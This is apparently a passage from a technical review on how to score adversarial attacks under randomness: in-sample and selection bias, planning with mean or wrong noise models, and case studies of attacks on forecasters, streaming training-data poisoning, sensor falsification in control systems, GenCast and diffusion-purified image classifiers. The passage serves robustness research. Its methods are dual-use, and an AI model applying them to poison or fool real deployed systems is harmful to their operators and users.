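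The remedy is to score the attack on *fresh noise*, meaning draws that played no part in building, tuning or selecting it. Once $u_n$ is fixed, a new draw $w'$ is independent of it, so $\mathbb{E}[c(u_n,w')\mid u_n]=C(u_n)$ and the mean realised cost is unbiased, however few draws the attacker used. Mak and colleagues combine the in-sample score with a fresh score to bracket the best achievable cost. In the table, the in-sample score averages 0.295 and the fresh score 0.386, on either side of the best achievable cost of 0.341. But if the optimiser stops short of the minimum, the in-sample score is no longer a valid lower bound.

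Scoring an attack on the same draw used to build it can also help to find faults in the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators of a randomised defence to fix one value of the randomness and check that the attack succeeds with that value. The attacker then knows the noise in advance, so a failure suggests a fault in the attack rather than a strong defence. A success is no evidence that the attack would work on another draw. To make an attack work on new draws, the paper recommends building it over several random choices.

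One of Zhang and colleagues' attackers plans against a single sampled sequence of future data ($n=1$), which they found sufficient. In the one-step example, a single draw would raise the expected cost from 0.341 to 0.568. But their attacker replans at every step, and each data item moves the victim's model only slightly, so errors from separate samples probably mostly cancel. They also score the attack on the data that actually arrive, not on the sampled sequence, which avoids the in-sample bias.

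Fresh draws are easy to produce when a computer generates the noise, but scarcer when the noise comes from a limited record, such as past weather. Holding back part of the record leaves less for building the attack. Cross-validation repeats the split several ways and averages the results. Its bias is smaller than that of the in-sample average and in the opposite direction, because each attack is built from fewer draws. In the one-step example, leaving out one of five draws at a time gives an average of 0.398, against a true value of 0.386. Iyengar and colleagues instead estimate the in-sample bias with a formula and subtract it, which requires solving the optimisation only once. In their test on a 40-asset portfolio with 100 samples, the in-sample average was too low and five-fold cross-validation too high, while the corrected score followed the true cost closely enough to identify the best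 setting.

### Keeping the best of many candidates

Many attack algorithms start from several different points, or produce a series of improving versions, and keep the candidate with the best score. If the scores are noisy, that candidate tends to have been lucky as well as good. Smith and Winkler called this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Let $C_i$ be the expected cost of candidate $i$ and $\hat C_i$ an unbiased score for it. Let $i^*$ have the lowest score and $j$ the lowest expected cost. Then

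$$\hat C_{i^*}-C_{i^*} \;\le\; \hat C_{i^*}-C_j \;\le\; \hat C_j-C_j .$$

The first step uses $C_j\le C_{i^*}$ and the second uses $\hat C_{i^*}\le\hat C_j$. The right-hand side has mean zero because $j$ does not depend on the scores. So the winner's score is, on average, too low or at best correct, even though every candidate's score was unbiased before selection.

The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and how close their true values are. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's score is too good by 0.85 standard errors with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between candidates reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper stated. Their 2007 correction gives new figures for three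 candidates with evenly spaced true values. At a spacing of one standard error, the winner's score is too good by 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At a spacing of two, the figure is 0.21, up from 0.05, even though the truly best candidate is selected 92 per cent of the time.

Suppose ten restarts in the one-step example all arrive at the best action, and the evaluator scores each on its own 100 draws. Each score has a standard error of 0.037. The lowest of the ten averages about 0.29, which is about 15 per cent below the true cost of 0.341 that all ten share. If the scores are normally distributed, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval around the lowest score would contain the true cost only 78 per cent of the time ($0.975^{10}$). *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals that allow for the selection, which are useful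 when an evaluator cannot obtain new draws.

The error can be much larger when each score is a single success or failure. Suppose an attack generates 50 versions of an input, tries each once against a randomised victim and keeps the first that succeeds. If each version has a one-try success of 0.1, the search finds an apparent success 99.5 per cent of the time, but the input it keeps works on only a tenth of new draws. The 99.5 per cent is the K-try success for an attacker who can submit all 50 versions to the real system, while the 10 per cent figure applies to one who must hand over a single finished input.

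Scoring the selected candidate again on fresh noise removes this bias, however many candidates were compared, although the selection may still have missed a better one. If a researcher tries several settings and reports the one with the best score on fresh noise, that score is biased again because the fresh draws were used to choose the setting.

Scoring all candidates on the same draws makes their errors similar and usually weakens the curse. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, two equally good candidates each have a score that is too high or too low with equal probability. With independent errors, at least one score is too high 75 per cent of the time. With identical errors the figure is 50 per cent, and picking the higher score adds no bias. But shared draws don't remove the bias when an attacker can adjust the action freely. The sampled attacker in the one-step example compared every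 possible action on the same $n$ draws, and its apparent cost was still 0.227/$n$ below the best achievable cost.

### Planning with the mean of the noise

An attacker can avoid sampling by replacing the noise with its mean and solving a problem without randomness. Chen and Zhu do this for environments with nonlinear dynamics. Their attacker sets all future noise to zero, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

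For a linear system with a quadratic cost, planning with the noise set to zero still gives the optimal rule, because that rule does not depend on the noise variance. In the one-step example, setting $w=0$ gives the action 0.909, which is the best noise-blind action and on average better than planning on five or even a hundred sampled draws. However, the planned cost of this action is 0.091, whereas its expected cost is 0.341. An evaluator who reports the planned cost therefore greatly understates the expected cost, even for an optimal attack.

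Curvature makes the action itself wrong. Suppose the system's output is $e^{u+w}$, the target is 2, effort is free and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cost is $(e^{u+w}-2)^2$. An attacker who assumes $w=0$ chooses $u=\ln 2$ and plans for a cost of zero. But positive noise now raises the output by more than equal negative noise lowers it, so the best action is smaller, $\ln2-1.5\sigma^2$. The two expected costs are

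$$4e^{2\sigma^2}-8e^{\sigma^2/2}+4 \quad\text{and}\quad 4\big(1-e^{-\sigma^2}\big).$$

Ignoring the noise is worse when the cost has a threshold. In the earlier variant, the attacker incurs a cost of 1 if $u+w$ falls below 1, plus $0.1u^2$ for effort. An attacker who assumes $w=0$ chooses $u=1$, exactly on the threshold, with a planned cost of 0.1. Any symmetrical noise then makes the attack fail half the time, so the expected cost is 0.6.

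| Standard deviation of noise | Curved output: mean-noise plan | Curved output: best action | Threshold: mean-noise plan | Threshold: best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 0.279 | 0.242 | 0.600 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 1.530 | 0.885 | 0.600 | 0.369 |

With the curved output, halving the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the loss from ignoring it by a factor of about 18, and halving it again cuts the loss by a factor of about 16. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this scaling holds generally for small noise if the system and cost are smooth, there are no constraints, and the attacker (a controller in the paper) plans again after each observation. Under these conditions, the error in the action is of order $\sigma^2$ and the added cost is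 of order $\sigma^4$. The cost is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the action adds a cost roughly proportional to the square of the error.

The threshold breaks the smoothness assumption, and the loss then grows as the noise shrinks. A small safety margin would prevent most failures, but the mean-noise plan has none. Messerer and colleagues observe a milder failure in a ten-step example whose cost rises steeply once the state falls below −0.1. They compute the expected cost over all 1,024 possible noise sequences. The fourth-power rule holds for small noise but, for the larger starting states, breaks down at a noise level of roughly 0.1, where the steep region begins to affect the solution. They conclude that planning for uncertainty brings a large benefit only when disturbances are large or there are constraints. Attacks scored only as successes or failures have such a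 constraint.

### Planning with the wrong distribution

An attacker may also average correctly over the wrong distribution. In the one-step example, assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 1 does not change the best action, but assuming a mean of 0 when the true value is 0.2 adds 0.036 to the expected cost. Yet the wrong mean is the smaller error by the usual measure of distance between distributions, the $L_1$ distance $\int|\hat P-P|$, which runs from 0 to 2. The distance is about 0.32 for the wrong mean and 0.65 for the wrong standard deviation. How much an error raises the expected cost depends on whether it affects the features of the noise that matter for the decision.

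A general guarantee has to cover the worst case. Zhang and colleagues derive one for an attacker who disturbs a stream of training data without knowing its distribution $P$. The cost per step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, and a cost $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The attacker plans perfectly for an estimate $\hat P$ whose $L_1$ distance from $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Compared with the optimal policy, the attacker's expected cost is then higher by at most

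$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, let $D$ be the largest difference between one policy's expected costs under $\hat P$ and under $P$. Misjudging the next data item contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon C_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, and everything after it at most $\gamma D$. Hence

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon C_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon C_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

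The attacker's chosen policy may look too cheap by $D$ and the optimal one too expensive by $D$, which gives the bound of $2D$.

No policy's total cost can exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the bound is $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\varepsilon$ and the largest possible cost is $100\,C_{\max}$. The bound is then informative only if the distance $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0101, so the estimate can misplace at most about half a per cent of the probability.

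Reaching that accuracy takes a great deal of data. For a stream whose items take one of $N$ values, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who estimates $P$ from $n$ independent samples loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big[(N+1)\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big]}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, 100 possible values and 95 per cent confidence, it drops below the largest possible cost only after about 1.4 million samples. Their attackers had 1,000 samples before the attack began, for which the bound is 38 times the largest possible cost. The theorem therefore cannot explain why those attackers came close to the clairvoyant's cost in most of the experiments. In the one-step example the actual loss from sampling was 0.227/$n$, which shrinks much faster than $n^{-1/2}$ because the cost is flat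 near its minimum.

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion allows the model to misplace a further share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the true and the estimated distributions still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. With the per-step costs themselves known, this gives

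$$D\le C_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right],$$

and they construct a pair of systems that reaches this limit exactly. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the new bound on $D$ is 83 per cent of the largest possible cost, where the old one is 495 per cent. The gain is smaller for the loss from planning, because that is again bounded by $2D$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound becomes uninformative at a distance of 0.0202 instead of 0.0101. An attack with a long horizon can suffer from a very small error in the assumed noise, although the worst case need not be typical.

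Fresh draws from a wrong noise distribution do not correct the error. If the noise in the one-step example has a standard deviation of 1 but an evaluator simulates it with 0.5, the evaluator will measure an expected cost of 0.341 however many new draws they use, while the real expected cost is 1.091. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such an error can become when an optimiser exploits it. They simulated a setting in which no rule for assigning refugees to cities could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. Scoring an optimised rule with a model fitted to past data nevertheless produced apparent gains of around 60 per cent.

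Bastani and colleagues also prove that choosing a rule with a model fitted to one half of the data and scoring it with a model fitted to the other half does not guarantee a correct score. Both models can share a bias, for instance because the fitting method pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse, and the optimiser favours decisions that this bias makes look better than they are. The same error can occur when a researcher tunes an attack on a simulated victim and scores it on new draws from the same simulation. New draws give an unbiased estimate of the attack's expected cost on the real system only if they come from that system or from an accurate model of it.

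## Simulated attacks on forecasts, learning systems and controllers

On a simulated system, an evaluator can draw as much fresh noise as they like and run several attacks on the same draw. Two papers from 2019 are early examples of doing both. Each attack is designed for a low expected cost, and the evaluators compare its realised cost with those of simpler attackers.

### Manipulating what a forecaster observes

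The attacker in Chen and Zhu's study disturbs an environment to mislead a forecaster, using the optimal policy derived earlier for linear systems. To score an attack, they drop the expectation and compute the cost of the run that took place:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big\|C^{\,t'-t}x_t-y^{\dagger}_{t'|t}\big\|^2_{Q_{t'|t}}+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u_t^2 .$$

Here $C^{\,t'-t}x_t$ is the forecast made at time $t$ for time $t'$, $y^{\dagger}_{t'|t}$ is the attacker's target for that forecast, and $\|v\|^2_Q$ means $v^\top Qv$, so $Q$ sets the weight on each forecast. The noise enters through the states $x_t$ and the policy's reactions to them.

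Their linear test environment runs for 15 steps from a starting value of 10 and follows

$$x_{t+1}=0.4x_t-0.3x_{t-1}-0.7x_{t-2}+u_t+w_t ,$$

with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. Left alone, it oscillates around zero. The forecaster uses slightly different coefficients (0.41, −0.29 and −0.68), and the attacker wants its next-step forecasts to follow an oscillation half as large. Chen and Zhu compare the optimal policy with no attack and with a *greedy* attacker, who at each step considers only the effort and the next forecast that the action can affect. They ran 50 noise sequences. The last column of the table multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{50}$ to recover the spread of single runs.

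| Attack | Mean realised cost | Standard error | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 1.20 | 8.5 |
| Optimal policy | 11.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Greedy | 1,492 | 12.99 | 92 |

One run of each would almost certainly have put these three in the right order, unlike in the one-step example, because the noise is small compared with an oscillation that starts at 10. Knowing the shocks in advance would also help the attacker very little. If the attacker cancelled a shock's later effects on the environment, a shock of size $e$ would add about $0.79e^2$ to the cost. Fourteen shocks of variance 0.01 therefore add at most about 0.11 to the optimal policy's expected cost, and advance knowledge could reduce it by no more than that. The experiment is thus a weak test of how well attacks perform under noise, though it tests planning ahead well.

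### Why the greedy attack did worse than no attack

The forecast depends on the three latest values of the environment, and the attacker can change only the newest. To raise the next forecast by 1, it has to raise that value by about 2.4 (1/0.41). The same value enters the forecasts one and two steps later with weights of −0.29 and −0.68, so raising it lowers those forecasts. The greedy attacker doesn't plan for this and then needs a still larger change to compensate.

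Substituting the greedy action into the environment's equation, with an effort price of $\lambda=0.1$, gives a system whose values eventually grow by about 19 per cent per step. Without noise, the total cost over the whole run would then be about 1,500 with the greedy attack and about 134 with no attack. Both figures are close to the reported means, so chance had almost nothing to do with the greedy attacker's failure. The size of the failure is sensitive to the effort price, however. Chen and Zhu's formula for scaling that price implies $\lambda=0.093$, which would raise the greedy cost to about 2,200.

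An attacker can always choose to do nothing, so an exactly optimal policy cannot have a higher expected cost than no attack, although its realised cost can be higher on individual draws. A greedy attacker has no such guarantee. Each of its actions is at least as good as inaction for the immediate cost in the current state, but its earlier actions may have produced a much worse state. Attackers who plan with an inaccurate model, or whose optimiser stops early, have no guarantee either. The expected cost of no attack is therefore an upper bound for only some algorithms, but it is a reference point for all of them and belongs in every comparison. If Chen and Zhu had reported only the two attacks, readers would have learned that the greedy one was worse than the other, but not that it was worse than no attack.

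### A fitted economic model and an unknown system

Chen and Zhu's second comparison uses a published model of quarterly growth in US output from 1947 to 1991. The model switches between four equations, each with its own noise, depending on whether growth in the previous quarter was positive and whether growth has since risen. The attacker wants every forecast of the tenth value to be near 0.01. No exact solution exists, so the attacker uses the mean-noise planning described earlier. Over 50 trials, the mean realised cost, in units of $10^{-4}$, was 6.87 (standard error 0.140) with no attack, 3.03 (0.018) with planning and 3.23 (0.019) with the greedy attack.

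Here the greedy attack halved the cost and came within 7 per cent of the planner, so its failure in the linear experiment reflects that system rather than greedy attacks in general. The two attacks' costs differ by 0.20, and a single run of either has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so noise can affect the comparison. If the costs are roughly normal, an evaluator who ran each attack once on independent noise would rank the greedy attack above the planner about one time in seven.

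A program drew the noise from normal distributions with the fitted model's standard deviations, although Chen and Zhu describe the data as real-world. The attacks were also large compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of between 0.006 and 0.013. In the run they illustrate, the planner added 0.059 to the growth rate at the fourth step and the greedy attacker added 0.072. The cost function penalised effort so lightly that an attack with a low realised cost could still be conspicuous.

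In the third experiment the attacker knows neither the environment nor the forecaster. It watches a nonlinear system for 17 steps, fits linear models to the latest observations, and then attacks, refitting the models as it goes. Chen and Zhu compare it with an "oracle" that knows the environment and the forecaster. Unlike a clairvoyant, the oracle doesn't know the coming noise. It also waits 17 steps, so it gains no advantage from starting earlier. Over 100 trials the mean realised cost was 4.20 for the learning attacker and 1.43 for the oracle.

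They give no standard errors for these two means. The omission matters more here than it would have in the linear experiment, because an attacker that fits a model to 15 data points may occasionally fit a very bad one. A single run with a cost 277 higher than the others would account for the difference between the means. The means may well reflect a typical difference, but a reader cannot check. The oracle also planned ten steps ahead and the learning attacker five, so the difference does not measure only the value of knowing the system.

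### Poisoning a stream of training data

The other 2019 study moves from forecasters to systems that learn continuously. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiments sees each training item $z_t$ as it arrives and passes an altered item $a_t$ to the victim, whose current model is $\theta_t$. They score an attack by

$$\tilde J(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t g(\theta_t,z_t,a_t),$$

where $g$ combines the distance from the attacker's goal with the size of the alteration, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is again 0.99.

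The simulations compare two practical attackers with three baselines: no attack, a greedy attack and a clairvoyant attacker. One practical attacker is the planner described earlier. The other uses reinforcement learning to train a policy once, before the attack, and then follows it.

The synthetic test draws data in equal proportion from two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1. The victim estimates the two centres, starting from −2 and +2, and the attacker tries to make it settle on −3 and +3. All five attackers faced the same stream of 500 items. The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between the no-attack and clairvoyant results each attacker achieved.

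| Attacker | Realised cost | Share of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
| Planning | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

These results come from one stream, so the difference of 2 between planning and reinforcement learning is too small to rank them. Another stream could reverse it, and so could a second run on the same stream, because the planner samples its imagined future at random and reinforcement learning involves random exploration. A different stream is very unlikely to remove the difference of about 2,100 between the greedy attacker and the planner, because each item moves the victim's estimates only slightly and the cost already averages over the effects of hundreds of items. But one stream gives no measure of spread, so the reader has to judge from the structure of the problem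 which differences are large enough to trust.

The greedy attacker failed here for a milder reason than in the linear forecasting experiment. It altered each item only a little, because the immediate benefit of a larger alteration would not have outweighed its cost. The two successful attackers made large, high-cost alterations early on to move the victim's estimates to the target, and then needed only small ones to keep them there.

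### Ten data sets and a time limit

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on ten tasks built from real data. In five, the attacker targets logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and in the other five, a clustering method. Two data sets appear in both groups, so there are eight in all, ranging from measurements of banknotes to images of handwritten digits. They turned each data set into a stream by drawing items at random with replacement, and also chose the victim's starting model and the attacker's target at random. Each attack lasted 300 rounds.

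Zhang and colleagues gave the two practical attackers the same 1,000 data items in advance and also matched their running time. Training the reinforcement-learning attacker took 24 hours on a 12-core processor, so they set the planner's horizon to keep its 300 decisions within that time. The horizon was 80 steps on seven tasks but only 20 on the other three.

The planner matched the clairvoyant on all seven tasks with the long horizon, and reinforcement learning beat the planner on the three tasks with the short horizon. The ranking of the two methods thus depends on the time limit, and a faster computer might have changed it. But without the limit, a method could have won by using more computation. The clairvoyant had the lowest final cost on all ten tasks, which mainly confirms that Zhang and colleagues had solved its optimisation problem well enough. They present these results as cost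 curves, without standard errors.

The greedy attacker was only slightly better than no attack on any of the ten. For logistic regression, the cost as written depends on the victim's model before the current item has changed it, so an attacker who minimised only that cost would leave every item alone. The reported greedy cost is slightly below that of no attack, so the experiments probably scored the updated model. Whether an evaluator measures the cost before or after the model updates can therefore change what the "greedy" attacker does.

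The round at which costs are compared also matters for the other baselines. Zhang and colleagues expected the cost of no attack to be an upper bound on the cost of any method. Yet in four of the logistic regression tasks, the two practical attackers had higher cumulative costs at around round 50 than both no attack and the greedy attacker, because their early alterations had added costs that later reductions had not yet offset. An evaluator who stopped there would have ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order. The clairvoyant minimises the total cost at the final round, so its cumulative cost may not be a lower bound at an earlier round, and may even be higher than that of no attack.

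### Averages over thousands of runs

Research on industrial control had already used large numbers of runs. Lakshminarayana, Teo and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*, studied an attacker who feeds false sensor readings to a controller that has an alarm. If the alarm sounds, the controller tries to remove the false part of the reading. A larger falsification does more damage if undetected, but is also more likely to set off the alarm. In their one-step example, the attack with the greatest average effect has a 30 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

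Realised results for such an attack fall into two groups, runs in which the falsification had its full effect and runs in which the controller cancelled it. A single run says little about the average of the two. Lakshminarayana and colleagues therefore calculate

$$\text{Cost}[t]=\frac1W\sum_{\omega=1}^{W}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\|e_\omega[\tau]\|^2,\qquad W=10{,}000,$$

where $e_\omega[\tau]$ is the error in the controller's estimate of the system's state at time $\tau$ in run $\omega$. This is a mean realised cost with the sign reversed, since the attacker wants it to be high. With 10,000 runs, its standard error is a hundredth of the standard deviation of one run. The optimised attack did more damage than either a constant falsification or a steadily growing one, both when the controller removed the false part exactly and when it did so with random errors.

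*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) compares an attack planned in advance with one that adapts to what the attacker observes, averaging over 25,000 runs. Both attacks trade damage to a controller's performance against the risk of detection. In theory, the best adaptive attack is at least as good on the combined objective of damage, stealth and effort, because an attacker who can adapt can also choose not to. In the paper's simulation of a one-dimensional example, the adaptive attack also does more damage.

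Zhou and Hu judge their very small estimates of detectability to be accurate because the variance is of an even lower order of magnitude. That comparison can mislead, because variance is in squared units. An estimate of 0.0001 with a variance of 0.000001 has a standard deviation of 0.001, ten times the estimate itself. The standard error is in the same units as the estimate, so comparing the two would show directly how accurate the estimate is.

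### What recent studies report

Reporting varies widely in other recent work, partly because some studies involve more randomness than others. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the attacker's objective has no noise term. Expected and realised cost are therefore equal, and one run from a given starting state gives the exact cost for that state.

Many attacks on forecasters also involve no random noise during a run. Most trained forecasters give the same output for the same input, so the results vary because the recorded series differ. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that studies of these attacks are recent and relatively few, and that they began by adapting methods from image classification with a different loss function. *INTARG*, whose attacker works online and cannot store the complete history, reports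 in its abstract that attacking fewer than 10 per cent of time steps increases prediction error by "up to 2.42×". This figure is a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of settings tried, so it cannot stand in for a mean.

Other studies include noise but show only examples. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compare their attack on a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances of the same size, and find that the attack causes a tracking error more than ten times larger. The random disturbances are a useful additional baseline because they separate the effect of a well-chosen disturbance from that of any disturbance. Yu, Zhao and colleagues do not say how many they drew.

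Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, alter the records from which an engineer designs a controller. For noise-free records, they prove that their attack makes the real system unstable under any controller that looks stable on the altered records, so a simulation is needed only to illustrate the theorem. The proof does not cover noisy records. For these, they plot a successful attack with measurement noise drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, but do not state the number of draws. If the plot shows a single draw, the evidence is weak, because one success in one trial is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any success probability above 5 per cent.

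Google's weather forecaster GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and refines it in 40 steps, so the same observations lead to different forecasts. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, found that the effect of an altered observation depends heavily on this initial noise. They built each attack over 50 optimisation steps with newly sampled noise, using a shortened version of the forecasting procedure, and then scored it on GenCast's own forecasts.

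Their score is the median change across five forecasts, calculated for 100 populated places on randomly chosen dates in 2022. At the largest disturbance they allowed, the average change was 24.6 degrees for temperature and 30.7 metres per second for wind speed. Their 90 per cent confidence interval covers variation across places and dates, but does not measure how much the result for one place on one day would change with five new forecasts. The median also differs from the mean when results are skewed, as they were in the one-step example. If forecasters act on the median of an ensemble, the median is the right score, and a single noise draw is then the noise in all five forecasts together.

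*Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) describes physical attacks on models that interpret video and reports how much the success rate varies between random seeds. For one victim model on two data sets, it repeats the whole procedure with three seeds, which change how training material for the attack is sampled. On the first data set the overall success rates were 32.1, 32.2 and 31.0 per cent, with a mean of 31.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7. On the second they were 36.9, 36.5 and 35.7 per cent. The main results use the first seed, which was slightly above the mean on both data sets.

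Three seeds allow only a rough estimate. A conventional 95 per cent interval for the first mean runs from about 30.1 to 33.4 per cent. This interval reflects randomness in the algorithm that builds the attack, not any noise in the victim. The difference between data splits is larger. On the first data set, the attack succeeded on 37.5 per cent of the training split but only 25.6 per cent of the validation split. The overall rate combines the two splits, so it partly measures success on the data used to build the attack.

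### What an exact replay can establish

In a simulation, an evaluator can replay the same noise with and without an attack and attribute the whole difference in cost to the attack. This is impossible for the suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle Airport, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without it. An evaluator can also set the simulated noise to zero, as in the calculation for the greedy attacker, to see whether a failure comes from chance or from the method.

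Replaying the same noise requires care when an attack changes which noise matters. In the model of US output, an attack can push the economy from one equation to another with larger shocks. The evaluator can keep a separate noise series for each equation, or draw one series of standard normal numbers and scale it to whichever equation applies. Both choices give every attack the correct expected cost, but the difference in cost between two attacks on a single draw depends on the choice. In Lakshminarayana and colleagues' system, the random error in the controller's correction matters only when the alarm sounds. If the program draws that error only then, two attacks that set off the alarm at different times will use different random numbers once their alarms differ, even with the same seed.

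A replay cannot show whether the simulated noise resembles the real noise. The standard errors in Chen and Zhu's economic experiment measure the scatter among 50 runs of the fitted model, and they would be just as small if real shocks had heavier tails or came in clusters. Zhang and colleagues used real data items but drew them independently, whereas real streams often drift. Their attackers also learned from 1,000 items drawn in the same way, so what they learned was certain to hold during the attack.

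Some of these assumptions can be tested. Lakshminarayana and colleagues compared their linear model of a power grid's voltage control with PowerWorld, a detailed simulator used by the power industry. They averaged 100 repetitions to remove the measurement noise, and the two voltage curves matched well. They then used the linear model to compute attacks and ran them in PowerWorld. The optimised attack lowered a voltage from its set point of 0.835 to 0.65 (as a fraction of the nominal voltage). These results are good evidence that the simple model describes the average behaviour of the detailed one, but because the noise was averaged out, they don't show its size or shape in a real grid.

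The difficulty is smaller when the victim itself generates the noise. Each GenCast forecast is a draw from the distribution an attacker would face, so Imgrund and colleagues did not have to model that part of the noise. They needed assumptions only about the observations and how much of them an attacker could change.

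## Experiments with image classifiers

An evaluator can sample the real noise at will in an image classifier that randomises its own processing, just as with GenCast. The evaluator can also fix the noise and reveal it to the attacker. Running an attack with and without that knowledge measures how much knowing the noise in advance helps against a real system. Published results of such tests disagree widely, partly because some researchers computed their attacks more accurately than others.

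### Attacking a purified picture

Most of this work concerns *diffusion-based purification*. The defence adds random noise to a picture to mask any small adversarial change. A diffusion model, a neural network that can turn noise into realistic pictures, then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. In DiffPure, the version that Nie and colleagues published in 2022, each removal step also adds a little new noise. A noise draw $\xi$ therefore consists of the *starting noise* and the *removal noise*.

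The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. *Robust accuracy* is the fraction of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If the evaluator scores each image on one noise draw, robust accuracy is one minus the attack's average success rate on a single try, so the attacker wants it to be low.

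The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. It then moves every colour value slightly in that direction and pulls the picture back inside the limit if necessary. Against a randomised classifier, the gradient differs from one noise draw to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the gradient of the average loss instead:

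$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\xi[L(x,\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla_x L(x,\xi)] \approx \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \nabla_x L(x,\xi_j).$$

Here $x$ is the altered picture and $L$ is the loss. The attacker draws $m$ new samples at every step and averages their gradients. The error of this estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so using ten samples instead of one reduces it by a factor of about three.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using different numbers of steps and samples.

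| Attack on DiffPure | Gradients per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% |
| 20 steps, 1 sample each | 20 | 69.0% |
| 20 steps, 10 samples each | 200 | 56.0% |
| 200 steps, 20 samples each | 4,000 | 48.9% |

The defence is the same in every row. With 1,024 images, each percentage has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the decline. Apart from that sampling error, each figure is an upper limit on the robust accuracy under the best noise-blind attack, and nothing in the table suggests that 4,000 gradients are enough to reach that accuracy. Evaluators often stop early because the attacks take so much computation. On larger images, the 200-step attack took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics processors.

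### Fixing the noise, then restoring it

A high robust accuracy can mean that the noise protects the classifier or that the attack is faulty. To tell these apart, the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends fixing the noise at one value and repairing the attack until it succeeds. The evaluator then gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall. The final score has to come from fresh noise because the aim is to find an image that still fools the classifier when the noise changes.

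In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked a purifier similar to DiffPure. Without an attack, the system labels about 86 per cent of pictures correctly. Robust accuracy was 23.7 per cent when they built and scored the attack on the same noise draw, and 77.4 per cent when they scored it on a different draw. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on the draw used to build it. This is the in-sample bias of planning with a single sample, in a system with thousands of adjustable numbers.

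The same bias can affect an attack before it is scored. AutoAttack, a widely used package that combines several attacks, has a version for randomised classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that this version accepted an altered picture as successful after a single wrong answer, so one lucky draw could make it keep a picture that usually failed. They changed the package to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one the classifier misclassified most often. Robust accuracy then fell from 62.1 to 56.3 per cent for DiffPure, and from 57.8 to 46.9 per cent for another purifier. Selecting on a lucky draw usually makes an attack look stronger than it is, but here it made the package discard better candidates, which exaggerated the strength of the defence.

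### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows about the noise. They used a purifier with the same mathematics as DiffPure but a smaller network. In all four settings, the attacker knows the purifier, the classifier, the image and its correct label. The settings differ in whether the attacker also knows the values of the starting noise and the removal noise that the evaluator will use for scoring.

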